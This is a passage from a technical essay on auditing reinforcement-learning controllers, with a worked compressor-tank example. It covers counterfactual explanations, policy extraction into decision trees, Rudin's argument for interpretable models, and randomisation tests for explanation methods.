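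The software can hold an alternative action for a while, such as a fixed pump voltage for 200 seconds, before returning control to the policy. In one test, one water level had at first moved the wrong way, so Kim and colleagues asked for the opposite of the controller's behaviour. This corrected that level but made the same problem worse in the other tank and worsened overall control. An engineer who saw only the first level would have wrongly blamed the controller.

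Lin, Lam and Fern argue in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) that explanations from simulated consequences are unsound, because nothing ties them to the calculation by which the agent preferred one action. This objection is serious when the explanation is meant to give the controller's reasons. But an incident investigator mainly wants to know what a quarter load would have done to the tank, and a good simulator is more relevant to that question than the critic. Comparing the two is also useful, since a large gap between the critic's pressure penalty and the simulated one suggests a mistake in training.

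Some methods shorten the table to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set would contain only the energy saving, so a safety auditor would need the full table to see the pressure penalty.

### Which earlier commands led to the incident

Suppose full load delivers 0.04 m³ of compressed air in each five-second step, consumers draw 0.03 m³, and the forecast stays at 0.97. The tank gains 0.01 m³ a step, as in the earlier example, and its pressure rises from 7.95 bar to over 8 bar in 20 seconds. At a quarter load, the tank would lose 0.02 m³ a step.

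Replacing the first command with a quarter load brings the pressure down to 7.918 bar. That is still inside the faulty corner, so the policy returns to full load and the tank passes 8 bar after 35 seconds. Replacing the first two commands brings the pressure down to 7.887 bar, which is outside the corner, so the ordinary formula sets a load of about 0.30 and the pressure keeps falling, preventing the incident. Changing any single command would only have delayed the incident, so an investigator who tested the commands one at a time could conclude that none of them caused it.

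Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, automate the search for better sequences. They measure how far an alternative sequence a′ departs from the recorded actions a by

D = Σ_t |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They look for the smallest D that gives a higher total reward. To find it, they train a second policy in a simulator and subtract a multiple of D from its reward at the end of each run. In their diabetes example, an hour of insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative with a D of 1.13 earned 13.7.

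In a simulated Moon landing, a method that searches for better action sequences found one for 81% of the test runs in a single environment. Rerunning the original policy without further training produced one for 61%. A better result in a rerun is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the cause.

Requiring only a higher reward is too lenient for a plant. In the example, changing one command gives a D of about 0.75, against 1.5 for changing two. The single change could earn a higher reward by shortening the time above 8 bar, so the search might return it and stop. An investigator should instead require the pressure to stay below the limit. The formula also penalizes changes to small commands heavily. Raising a load from 0.1 to 0.4 gives a D of about 3, four times as much as cutting full load to a quarter.

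The tank calculation assumes that the investigator knows exactly how much air consumers drew. Often a model gives only probabilities, which don't determine what would have happened on a particular day. Suppose the tank exceeds 8 bar in 60% of cases at full load and 20% at a quarter load, and an overpressure was recorded at full load. If every disturbance that overfills the tank at a quarter load also does so at full load, the tank would still have exceeded 8 bar at a quarter load with probability 0.2/0.6, or one in three. If different disturbances overfill it at each load, that probability could be zero, even though the data are the same.

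*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates bounds that cover all such accounts, subject to assumptions that exclude strange ones. One assumption is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative case, which here raises the lower bound from zero to 20%. The bounds also allow for the uncertainty in probabilities estimated from limited data. The method then searches for the fewest changes of action that would have achieved a required result under every remaining model. In a plant, physics can narrow the range further, because more air in the tank means more pressure whatever the disturbance.

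Their method works with a finite list of states, so a plant would have to divide pressure into bands. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, handle continuous states but show that the general problem is unlikely to have an efficient solution. Their search guarantees the best answer only if small changes in the state have limited effects on what follows. A relief valve that opens suddenly could violate this condition.

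A list of commands may also fail to reveal the cause, since one faulty rule produced all of them. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a method that searches for the smallest change to the policy itself that would reach a target performance. For the example controller, a good answer would change the load only above 7.9 bar and 0.95, which would show the developer what to repair. However, the search can find different, equally small changes depending on where it starts, so the repair it finds may not be the only one.

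### Scoring the steps of a sequence

Mahale examines what happens when an investigator scores each step of a sequence by its effect on the outcome. The paper is a single-author draft from September 2026 about software agents. Mahale has tested the methods only on artificial examples, but the main results are simple enough to check by hand.

In the four-step chain introduced earlier, each step has the value 0 or 1. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin tosses. Step 2 is the retrieval, and step 4 copies its value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

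y = 0.5 × step 2 + 0.5 × step 4

so steps 1 and 3 have no effect. In the recorded run, the values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and y is 1.

To score a step, the analyst resamples its value and calculates how far the average outcome moves from the recorded one. The marginal total effect also resamples all later steps. The total effect with common random numbers reruns them using the random draws from the recorded run. A direct effect keeps the later actions as recorded.

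| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect with common random numbers | Direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, acts on the retrieval | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal measure gives the irrelevant step 1 the same score as the decisive step 2. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the average outcome drops to 0.5 whichever step is redrawn. Mahale proves that this tie occurs in every run of the chain, so no threshold could separate the two steps. Repeating the recorded draws fixes this, because step 2 then comes out as before and step 1 scores exactly zero.

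A score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. Suppose step 4 reversed the retrieved value in the recorded run. With step 2 at 1 and step 4 at 0, the outcome is 0.5. If step 2 had been 0, step 4 would have been 1, and the outcome would still have been 0.5. The retrieval affects the outcome by two paths that cancel, so its total effect is zero while its direct effect is still −0.25. On this chain the cancellation occurs in one run in ten, and only because the two paths have equal weight. A step also scores zero if redrawing it always returns the same action, because the analyst never tests an alternative.

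### Rerunning an incident in a plant

A policy without randomness returns the same load each time its action is redrawn, so every command would score zero. The investigator has to impose a different load instead and state which one, because a quarter load, an idle compressor and the operator's usual setting could all give different answers.

Tracing an incident to its cause can involve the same confusion between relevant and irrelevant steps. Suppose one simulated afternoon in twenty ends in an overpressure. An investigator takes an afternoon that did, changes the setting of a fan in another building at noon, and reruns the afternoon with newly simulated demand. In 19 runs out of 20 there is no overpressure, so the fan appears to have caused the incident. Rerunning the afternoon with the demand that actually occurred avoids this error.

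To repeat the demand, an investigator has to measure it. In the tank example, they could estimate consumption by subtracting the air that stayed in the tank from the air delivered, but this would count leaks as consumption, and sensor errors would distort the result. Estimated consumption can also depend on the pressure, since leaks lose more air when the tank is fuller. When it does, holding consumption at its recorded value is only approximately right.

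The comparison also needs a simulator, and the investigator should rerun the incident in it unchanged before testing alternatives. If the simulated pressure differs from the recorded pressure by up to 0.03 bar, an alternative run that peaks at 7.98 bar doesn't show that the tank would have stayed below 8 bar. For software agents, Mahale similarly proposes disregarding any effect smaller than the mismatch in an unaltered replay.

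The investigator must also decide what to assume about the commands that follow the changed ones. If the first two commands are changed to quarter load and the recorded full-load commands follow, the tank passes 8 bar after 50 seconds. If the policy can respond to the lower pressure, the tank stays below the limit. The first calculation gives the direct effect of the change and the second gives the total effect. An investigator who reports only one should say which it is.

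### Records for causal analysis

Mahale sets out twelve requirements for records, grouped into levels. The plant examples in the table are adaptations, since the original concerns software agents.

| Level | What the record allows | What a compressor plant would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | Event logs in whatever detail the provider chooses, as under the AI Act |
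| L1 | Reconstructing the steps that led to an outcome | Linked records of inputs, proposals and commands, and a fixed definition of overpressure |
| L2 | Rerunning a step with a different action and the same randomness | Measured consumption, recorded forecasts, the exact policy and software, and a simulator |
| L3 | An attribution that can withstand a challenge | Longer retention, records joined across companies, and effects reported with their uncertainty |

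Replaying the policy on the log described earlier reaches roughly L1. It can reproduce the controller's actions but not show how the plant would have responded to different ones. Adding measured consumption and a tested simulator would close most of that gap.

For software agents, the most urgent requirement is to record how each random choice was made, which costs nothing if it is designed in from the start but cannot be added later. The most expensive requirement is to store the probabilities behind each choice. A plant whose policy has no randomness avoids both requirements but has to pay for flow meters. Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and no provider has yet tried to meet the specification.

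Mahale also asks providers to keep the execution record as long as the technical documentation, because the AI Act allows the logs to be deleted after six months. If a dispute over an overpressure began a year after the event, the investigator could still read how the controller was designed but might not have the command and consumption records needed for a rerun.

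## Replacing or summarising the policy with readable rules

An explanation of one action or incident covers only the states involved. To describe a controller's behaviour in every state, a developer can train a surrogate policy, which researchers call policy extraction. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action.

The plant can then replace the network with the tree, or leave the network in control and give the auditor the tree as an explanation. The tree is much stronger evidence if it replaces the network.

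### How VIPER extracts a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the VIPER algorithm, which needs a trained network, a simulator, and estimates of Q(s, a), the return expected from taking action a in state s.

1. Run the network in the simulator and record the states it visits, with the network's action in each.
2. Weight each state by how much a wrong action there would cost, and draw a training set in proportion to the weights.
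3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree in the simulator, record the states it visits, and label them with the actions the network would have taken.
5. Add these states to the data and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is needed because a tree's mistakes can take the plant to states that the network never visits. If a tree runs the compressor slightly too hard, the tank reaches pressures that don't occur in the network's runs, and the tree has no examples of how to recover.

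The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return if the network chooses the action, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. Suppose the example compressor could run only at full load or a quarter load. At 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, the invented estimates in the previous section were −4.2 for full load, which the network chooses, and −5.6 for a quarter load. The weight is −4.2 + 5.6 = 1.4. If the two loads differ by only 0.1 in an ordinary state, VIPER is 14 times as likely to draw the state at 7.95 bar.

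Those estimates were too high for full load. With the corrected value of −6.2, the network's action is the worst one available, and the weight is −6.2 + 6.2 = 0. VIPER would then never draw this state, and the tree would probably not copy the defect. That is an advantage if the tree replaces the network, but not if it is supposed to explain the network, because the defect is what the auditor most needs to know about.

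When a network doesn't estimate Q, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that it gives each action. The weights then reflect how strongly the network prefers an action, which may have little to do with how serious a mistake would be.

The weights are there because agreement with the network does not reliably predict performance. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that has a reward of, say, 30 near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. To collect the larger reward, a policy has to go left and then step down just before the end. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, although it agrees with the best policy at every step but one, while a policy that always goes right earns nearly 30 despite disagreeing at almost every step.

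Weighting also produces smaller trees. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) for a perfect score, while DAGGER, an older method that counts all disagreements equally, needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that if a tree approximates the network badly, the extracted policy will perform badly.

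### Installing the tree or only reading it

When the tree itself runs as the controller, an engineer can check its rules exactly and change them. Bastani and colleagues did both with a simplified version of Pong, where a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They used VIPER to turn a network that had played perfectly in 50 test games into a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly. A program that checks logical formulas then found a flaw in the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the corrected tree never loses under the game's equations.

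The network did not have this flaw, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it has others. If the network had stayed in control, an auditor reading the tree would have found a fault the controller didn't have, and the proof for the repaired tree would not have applied to the controller.

The example controller can be written as a tree with three outcomes:

- at 7.9 bar or below, use the ordinary formula
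- above 7.9 bar with a forecast of 0.95 or below, use the ordinary formula
- above 7.9 bar with a forecast above 0.95, set full load.

An engineer who reads the last rule would see at once that it is wrong. Replacing it with the ordinary formula repairs the controller if the tree runs the compressor. If the network does, editing the tree does not affect the plant, and the developer has to retrain the network or limit its output.

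### How high fidelity can hide a defect

An auditor would see that rule only if the extracted tree contained it. Suppose one in every 1,000 states the plant visits lies in the faulty corner, and the developer offers the ordinary formula alone as a surrogate. In a test on 10,000 visited states, the formula matches the network in 9,990, so its fidelity is 99.9%. It is wrong in all ten dangerous states, where the network sets full load with the tank almost full and the formula gives about a quarter load.

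Methods that keep trees small tend to cause this omission. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a standard way to balance accuracy against size, which is to minimise

error rate + λ × size

where size can be the number of outcomes in the tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra outcome is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The faulty corner takes two extra outcomes and lowers the error rate by only 0.1 points, so the best tree by this measure leaves it out. VIPER's weights would help, but not enough. With a weight of 1.4 in the corner and 0.1 elsewhere, the corner's share of the training set rises from 0.1% to 1.4%, still less than the two points that the extra outcomes cost.

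Developers may also prune a tree after extracting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes retesting pruned trees on the same benchmark and comparing successive trees to see which branches were removed. An auditor should ask to see the removed branches, because a benchmark score may barely change when a tree loses a rule that applies once in 1,000 steps.

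A surrogate can agree with the network in every recorded state and still use the wrong inputs. The attribution section described a plant whose records contained only two states, 7.5 bar with a forecast of 0.5 and 7.95 bar with a forecast of 1.0. The network sets half load in the first and full load in the second. A tree with a single test, "full load above 7.7 bar, otherwise half load", matches it in both states. But at 7.95 bar with a forecast of 0.5, the network sets a load of 0.05 and the tree sets full load.

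Rudin gives a similar example from criminal justice, in which a model uses only a defendant's age and criminal history. A surrogate could still predict the model's output from race, because race is correlated with both. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A fidelity figure means little unless the auditor knows which states it was measured on. The auditor should ask for the overall fidelity, the fidelity near each safety limit, and the largest disagreement between the rules and the policy, including the state where it occurs. An auditor with access to the network can also choose the test states.

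### A gear-shifting policy as a table of 30 entries

Car manufacturers have practical reasons to install the readable version of a policy. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, doesn't account for machine learning, and engineers already control engines and gearboxes with look-up tables. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) turns a learned gear-shifting policy into such a table.

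Their network chose a gear based on vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward penalised fuel use and departures from a prescribed speed. They ran the network on an even grid with 100 values of each input, a million combinations in all, and fitted trees to the results rather than to a record of the states it visited. On a similar grid of 10,000 states, 50 would fall in the example controller's faulty corner, so the developer would at least have data from it.

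To convert a tree into a table, they collected every threshold at which the tree tests an input. One tree, which made at most three tests before choosing a gear, had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal. These thresholds divide the inputs into 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations of ranges, each with one gear.

They tested the results in a simulation of a standard American driving cycle. A speed fault occurs when the car leaves the permitted speed range for more than a second. The European test procedure they followed allows up to ten faults.

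| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with at most three tests per decision | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing shift logic | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept the car within its speed range better than the network did, but it retained only about a quarter of the network's fuel saving. Laflamme and colleagues extracted trees from 34 networks and chose the smallest one that beat the existing logic on this cycle, so this was a favourable case. On driving cycles the networks had not trained on, trees of this size generally used more fuel than the networks, and their results varied more. Trees with up to six tests per decision behaved much like the networks.

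The trees consistently matched the networks only when they used about nine tests per decision. Such a tree can have up to 511 thresholds. If these were all different and spread evenly over the three inputs, the table would have about five million entries, too many for anyone to review.

Reading the small table exposed a mistake. At high vehicle speed, high engine speed and light pedal pressure, the table selects gear 5, while the entries for lower engine speeds select gear 8. During the test, the tree shifted down to gear 5 while the network stayed in gear 8, so the mistake came from the tree's imitation of the network. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers could change the entry to 8 and test the table again.

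Other problems are harder to see in a table. Both the network and the tree changed gear far more often than the existing logic because the reward did not include comfort or wear. Each entry can look sensible on its own even when the car moves rapidly between entries, so the engineers still had to run the table to find out how often it changed gear.

### A surrogate for a reactor cooling policy

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies a submarine reactor and leaves the network in control. If a coolant pump fails, water can still circulate because hot water rises and cooled water sinks. In a simulated loop with two legs, a learned policy keeps the temperature below a limit by switching on and off eight heaters, which represent the reactor's power. Its seven inputs are the submarine's angle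 and three temperatures for each leg, one current and two from earlier steps.

The surrogate is a decision tree with up to 11 tests per decision, fitted and evaluated on 6,000 pairs of states and actions. It agrees with the policy in up to 97% of cases, although it uses only the two current temperatures. Montana and colleagues left out the other inputs to make the rules easier to interpret, and say that this makes the tree unusable as a controller. Leaving them out also limits what the tree can explain. The policy can distinguish a rising temperature from a falling one, but the tree gives the same action for both.

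The tree still revealed an important behaviour, as its rules turn all the heaters on when the two legs have very different temperatures. Montana and colleagues call this undesirable but arguably not a concern, since the physics of the loop prevents such differences and the policy never reaches those states.

A stuck sensor could report such a difference while both legs were hot, and the policy might then turn on every heater. The tests covered input errors of a few degrees, but a stuck sensor could be wrong by much more. An auditor should run the network itself on such readings, because a tree gives an action for every state, even those where it had no data to imitate.

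### Trees that explain a shield

A tree can also describe a shield, the software that blocks a policy's unsafe actions. A shield is often a table of the actions permitted in each state, and can be as hard to read as the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) divides the explanation of a shield into three levels.

In one example, a vehicle is four metres from an obstacle and the shield blocks it from keeping its speed. The top-level tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not, because the obstacle is between three and ten metres away. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed at less than five metres. The last level shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would be two metres from the obstacle after one step and would then collide within two more steps even if it braked.

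| Test case | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

These figures are for simulated motorway driving. The levels help most where a single tree is large, but with three lanes and a fixed speed, the two levels together have slightly more nodes than the single tree. The trees are small partly because users can supply helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

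The top-level tree classifies every state correctly, which is possible because the shield works with a finite list of states. It therefore avoids the fidelity problem, but only for the shield. Its rules about what is dangerous are only as good as the model used to build the shield, and they do not explain why the network proposed a blocked action. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave user tests to later work.

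### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin thinks developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes uses and build interpretable ones instead. Her examples are mainly predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but her argument is general. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, its user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. When something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the original model and the model that explains it.

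She also rejects the belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are well-structured and meaningful. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. A list of three rules based on sex, age and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict faults in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the models helped more, because it helped the team find errors in the data.

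Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require developers to report how well interpretable methods perform. The later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which deployers would have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This is almost impossible to prove because nobody can try every interpretable model. According to the survey, the rule would nearly eliminate opaque models from high-stakes decisions.

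Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong fits surrogates best, and doesn't fit a limited statement about the network itself. For instance, it is true and useful to say that at a forecast of 0.97 the example controller raises the load from 0.288 to 1 as the pressure passes 7.9 bar, although this covers very few states. The tree with three outcomes is also an exception, as it describes the whole controller and is right everywhere. But it supports her conclusion, because a plant with such a tree has no reason to keep the network.

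### Performance, tree size and the number of inputs

The usual objections to Rudin's argument are that readable policies perform worse, that accurate trees are too large to read, and that plants with many inputs need neural networks. Her evidence comes from prediction tasks, where one error usually affects one case. A controller's error changes the next state it must handle, so results from control problems are a better test of her argument.

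| Problem | Network | Readable policy | Size of the readable policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, score | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Simulated running robot, score | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Gear shifting, miles per gallon | 46.50 | 40.88 | 30 table entries |
| Simulated cart and pole, penalty (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.69 with fuzzy rules, 2.71 with equations | A few rules or a short equation |

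The first two rows come from Bastani and colleagues, the third from Laflamme and colleagues, and the last from Hein and colleagues. The policies in the last row, which were learned directly, did slightly better than the network and also better than a PID controller, which had a penalty of 3.04. On this evidence, readable policies don't have to perform worse on small problems.

On the harder problems, readable rules either perform worse or become very large. The running robot's tree scored only 4% less than its network, but it has 9,757 nodes and 4,879 outcomes. A reviewer who spent one minute on each outcome would need about 81 hours. The small gear-shifting table takes minutes to read, but it loses most of the fuel saving.

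Part of the loss comes from the method used to fit the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, trained on two months of data and evaluated on 14 days. With enough tests, trees grown step by step, which could be deeper on some branches than others, came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. A good small tree may therefore exist even when one method fails to find it.

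However, *SPOT* (2025), which argues for learning trees directly, notes that finding the best tree is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time, but considers a flawed model worse in a high-stakes use. Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn a table directly. This took more data than training a network, they had to choose the divisions by hand, and the table could not handle situations missing from its training.

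A tree's size is less of a problem for tracing one decision than for approving the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 769 nodes, about nine tests lead to each action, so an investigator can easily trace one decision after an incident. Approving the whole policy would mean reviewing 385 outcomes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly says that the rules behind any action of a VIPER tree can always be listed, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. It also describes VIPER as limited to discrete actions, which would exclude a continuous compressor load. Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree for the running robot's continuous movements, but it had 9,757 nodes.

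Trees also suit some policies badly. An engineer can write the example controller's ordinary formula on one line, but a tree with a fixed load for each outcome would need about 160 outcomes, on an even grid, to stay within 0.05 of it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes comparing different kinds of policy by how much time and memory they need to run, since studies with people are expensive. However, the engineer who has to approve a program can still find it confusing even if it is short and fast.

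Short equations can also be hard to interpret. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) summarises policies for Atari games, and one of its equations for Ms. Pac-Man has eight terms, with inputs labelled x₂ to x₁₅ and coefficients as small as 0.0000129. A reader can calculate the result, but needs to know what every input means to judge whether it is sensible.

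Hein and colleagues' equation for the physical cart and pole is easier to judge. Their method selected five of 50 available inputs and produced

force = 25θₜ − θₜ₋₉ / (0.65 + θ̇ₜ₋₈) + ρₜ₋₇ + ρ̇ₜ₋₁

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, a dot marks a rate of change, and the subscripts count time steps. An engineer who reads the equation will notice the division. If the pole's rate of rotation eight steps earlier was −0.65, the controller divides by zero. With an earlier angle of 0.1, the second term is −10 at a rate of −0.64 and +10 at −0.66. The cart may never reach those rates while it balances, so a successful demonstration might not reveal the problem. In a network, the same jump would be spread over many weights, where nobody could read it.

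When a system has very many inputs, researchers may be able to make only part of it readable. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained policies to set up to 197 accelerating cavities in a simulated particle accelerator. The policy was a network, and a second model, either another network or a readable equation, predicted the beam's energy. In a test with eight cavities, the equation closely matched the known physics. With all 197, the version with the equation missed the energy target in one of eight trials for two of the three objectives, while the version with a second network always reached it. A standard method without either model did much worse, so the equation kept most of the benefit of adding a model. Operators could check how the system predicted energy, but not how the policy chose its settings.

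A compressor station is much more like the cart and pole than the accelerator. Bezold and colleagues' largest configuration has nine inputs, all physical quantities an engineer would recognise, and Rudin's argument is strongest for problems like this. A regulator could therefore adopt her weaker proposal and ask the developer to report the performance and size of the best readable policy alongside those of the network. If the network saved 4% of the plant's energy and a tree with 30 outcomes saved 3%, the regulator could ask whether the extra percentage point justifies using a controller that nobody can read.

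## Testing whether an explanation can be relied on

If a plant keeps its network, the auditor needs to know whether the explanations that come with it are true. Plausibility is a poor guide, because the Shapley values for the example controller's most dangerous action looked perfectly sensible. An auditor can put an explanation through five tests, roughly in order of effort:

1. reproduce it from the stored policy
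2. vary the baseline and the random seed
3. compare it with explanations from other methods
4. randomise the policy's weights and see whether the explanation changes
5. derive a prediction from it and check the prediction against the policy.

### Reproducing the explanation and varying its settings

To reproduce an attribution, the auditor needs the policy, the state, the baseline, the software version, the number of samples and the random seed. For the example controller at 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, four runs of the policy are enough to recover the contributions of −0.075 for pressure and +0.575 for the forecast. An auditor without access to the policy can still check their sum, 0.5, which should equal the load in this state minus the load at the baseline. This check catches copying errors and some misreported baselines, but it does not catch an unhelpful baseline that is reported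 correctly.

The next step is to change the baseline and check which claims still hold. Across the four baselines compared earlier, the forecast's contribution was always positive or zero, so the claim that high expected demand raised the load is fairly safe. Pressure's contribution changed sign, ranging from −0.075 to +0.315. An auditor should therefore reject the claim that pressure lowered the load, although it was true for the developer's baseline.

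The random seed can change an explanation whenever the software samples background states or combinations of inputs. Suppose repeated runs give pressure contributions that scatter around −0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 23% of single runs will have the wrong sign, compared with less than 1% of ten-run averages.

The result of testing an explanation method can also depend on the random seed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for features inside a neural network with the measured effects of changing those features. With one seed, which gave one random selection of features, the correlation was −0.083, which on its own would suggest that the scores were useless. Over ten selections, the correlation averaged +0.264 (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.382), a weak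 but positive relationship.

Training also uses a random seed, which can affect the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint on correlated inputs, reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds and explained on the same test set. The ranking was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and the least stable pair had a flip rate of 0.51, about what a coin toss would give. The models were not control policies, but a compressed-air controller also has correlated inputs, since tank pressure depends on the compressor loads.

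A ranking that changes after retraining can still be correct, because the two networks may really use their inputs differently. But an auditor can't assume that an explanation of version 14 of a policy also applies to version 15.

### Comparing methods

Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four methods to the same trained model's prediction for one person in a standard income dataset. SHAP assigned a large share of the credit to the first of the twelve inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. Bezold and colleagues found a milder disagreement in the compressed-air study, where gradients and SHAP produced different rankings.

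At 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, three methods give three accounts of the example controller's action:

| Method | Result | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 for both inputs | Would a tiny change alter the load? |
| Shapley values, normal baseline | −0.075 for pressure, +0.575 for the forecast | How does the load differ from that of a normal day? |
| Nearest change in pressure | 7.90 bar, load 0.30 | How far must the pressure fall to change the load substantially? |

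All three results are correct, so the auditor can't settle the disagreement by choosing the best method, but can use it as a clue. If an input has a zero gradient and a large Shapley value, the load must change somewhere between the baseline and the actual state. The auditor can find the jump by running the policy on states between the two.

### Randomising the policy's weights

An explanation of a trained policy should change if someone replaces the policy's weights with random numbers. If it stays the same, it describes something other than what the policy learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tried this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised their largest network, Inception v3, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each stage.

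When parts of the network were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without a trained model.

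Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible.

Integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random, and the correlation between signed scores dropped almost immediately to about zero.

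The problem with absolute scores carries over to plant readings, but the edge-detector problem probably doesn't, because plant readings have no edges. For a linear policy and a single baseline, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the baseline, and integrated gradients gives the same number. Suppose the example controller is at 7.95 bar with a forecast of 0.55, and the baseline is the usual 7.5 bar and 0.5. Pressure is 0.45 from its baseline and the forecast is 0.05 from its own, so their contributions are −0.45 and +0.02. If both weights are replaced with random numbers between −1 and 1, pressure still ranks first by absolute score in 17 cases out of 18, because it is nine times as far from its baseline, but the sign of its contribution is correct only half the time.

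An auditor who runs this test on a plant controller should therefore compare signed values rather than rankings, and use many states and several random networks. With only two inputs, a single random network reproduces both signs by chance one time in four. The test takes minutes for a small network.

Gradients and directly calculated Shapley values will usually pass the test because they are computed from the policy itself. The test is more likely to catch an explanation that no longer depends on the policy. For example, Beechey and Şimşek's separately trained explanation networks would return the same attributions for a randomised policy until someone retrained them, as would a surrogate tree extracted from an earlier version of the policy.

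The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the layer-by-layer version to check a new image classifier. But passing is far from sufficient. The reassuring attribution at 7.95 bar would pass, because random weights would change it, and it would still conceal the defect.

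Bordt and colleagues found a case closer to plant data in which shuffling the labels made little difference to the explanations. They trained a classifier on a table of breast cancer measurements to 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. In the example they show, the SHAP explanations of the two versions are hard to tell apart. A controller has no labels to shuffle, but a developer could train one with the rewards shuffled between time steps. Bezold and colleagues' comparison with a policy trained for five iterations was a milder version of this test, and the explanation did change.

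### Deriving a prediction and checking it

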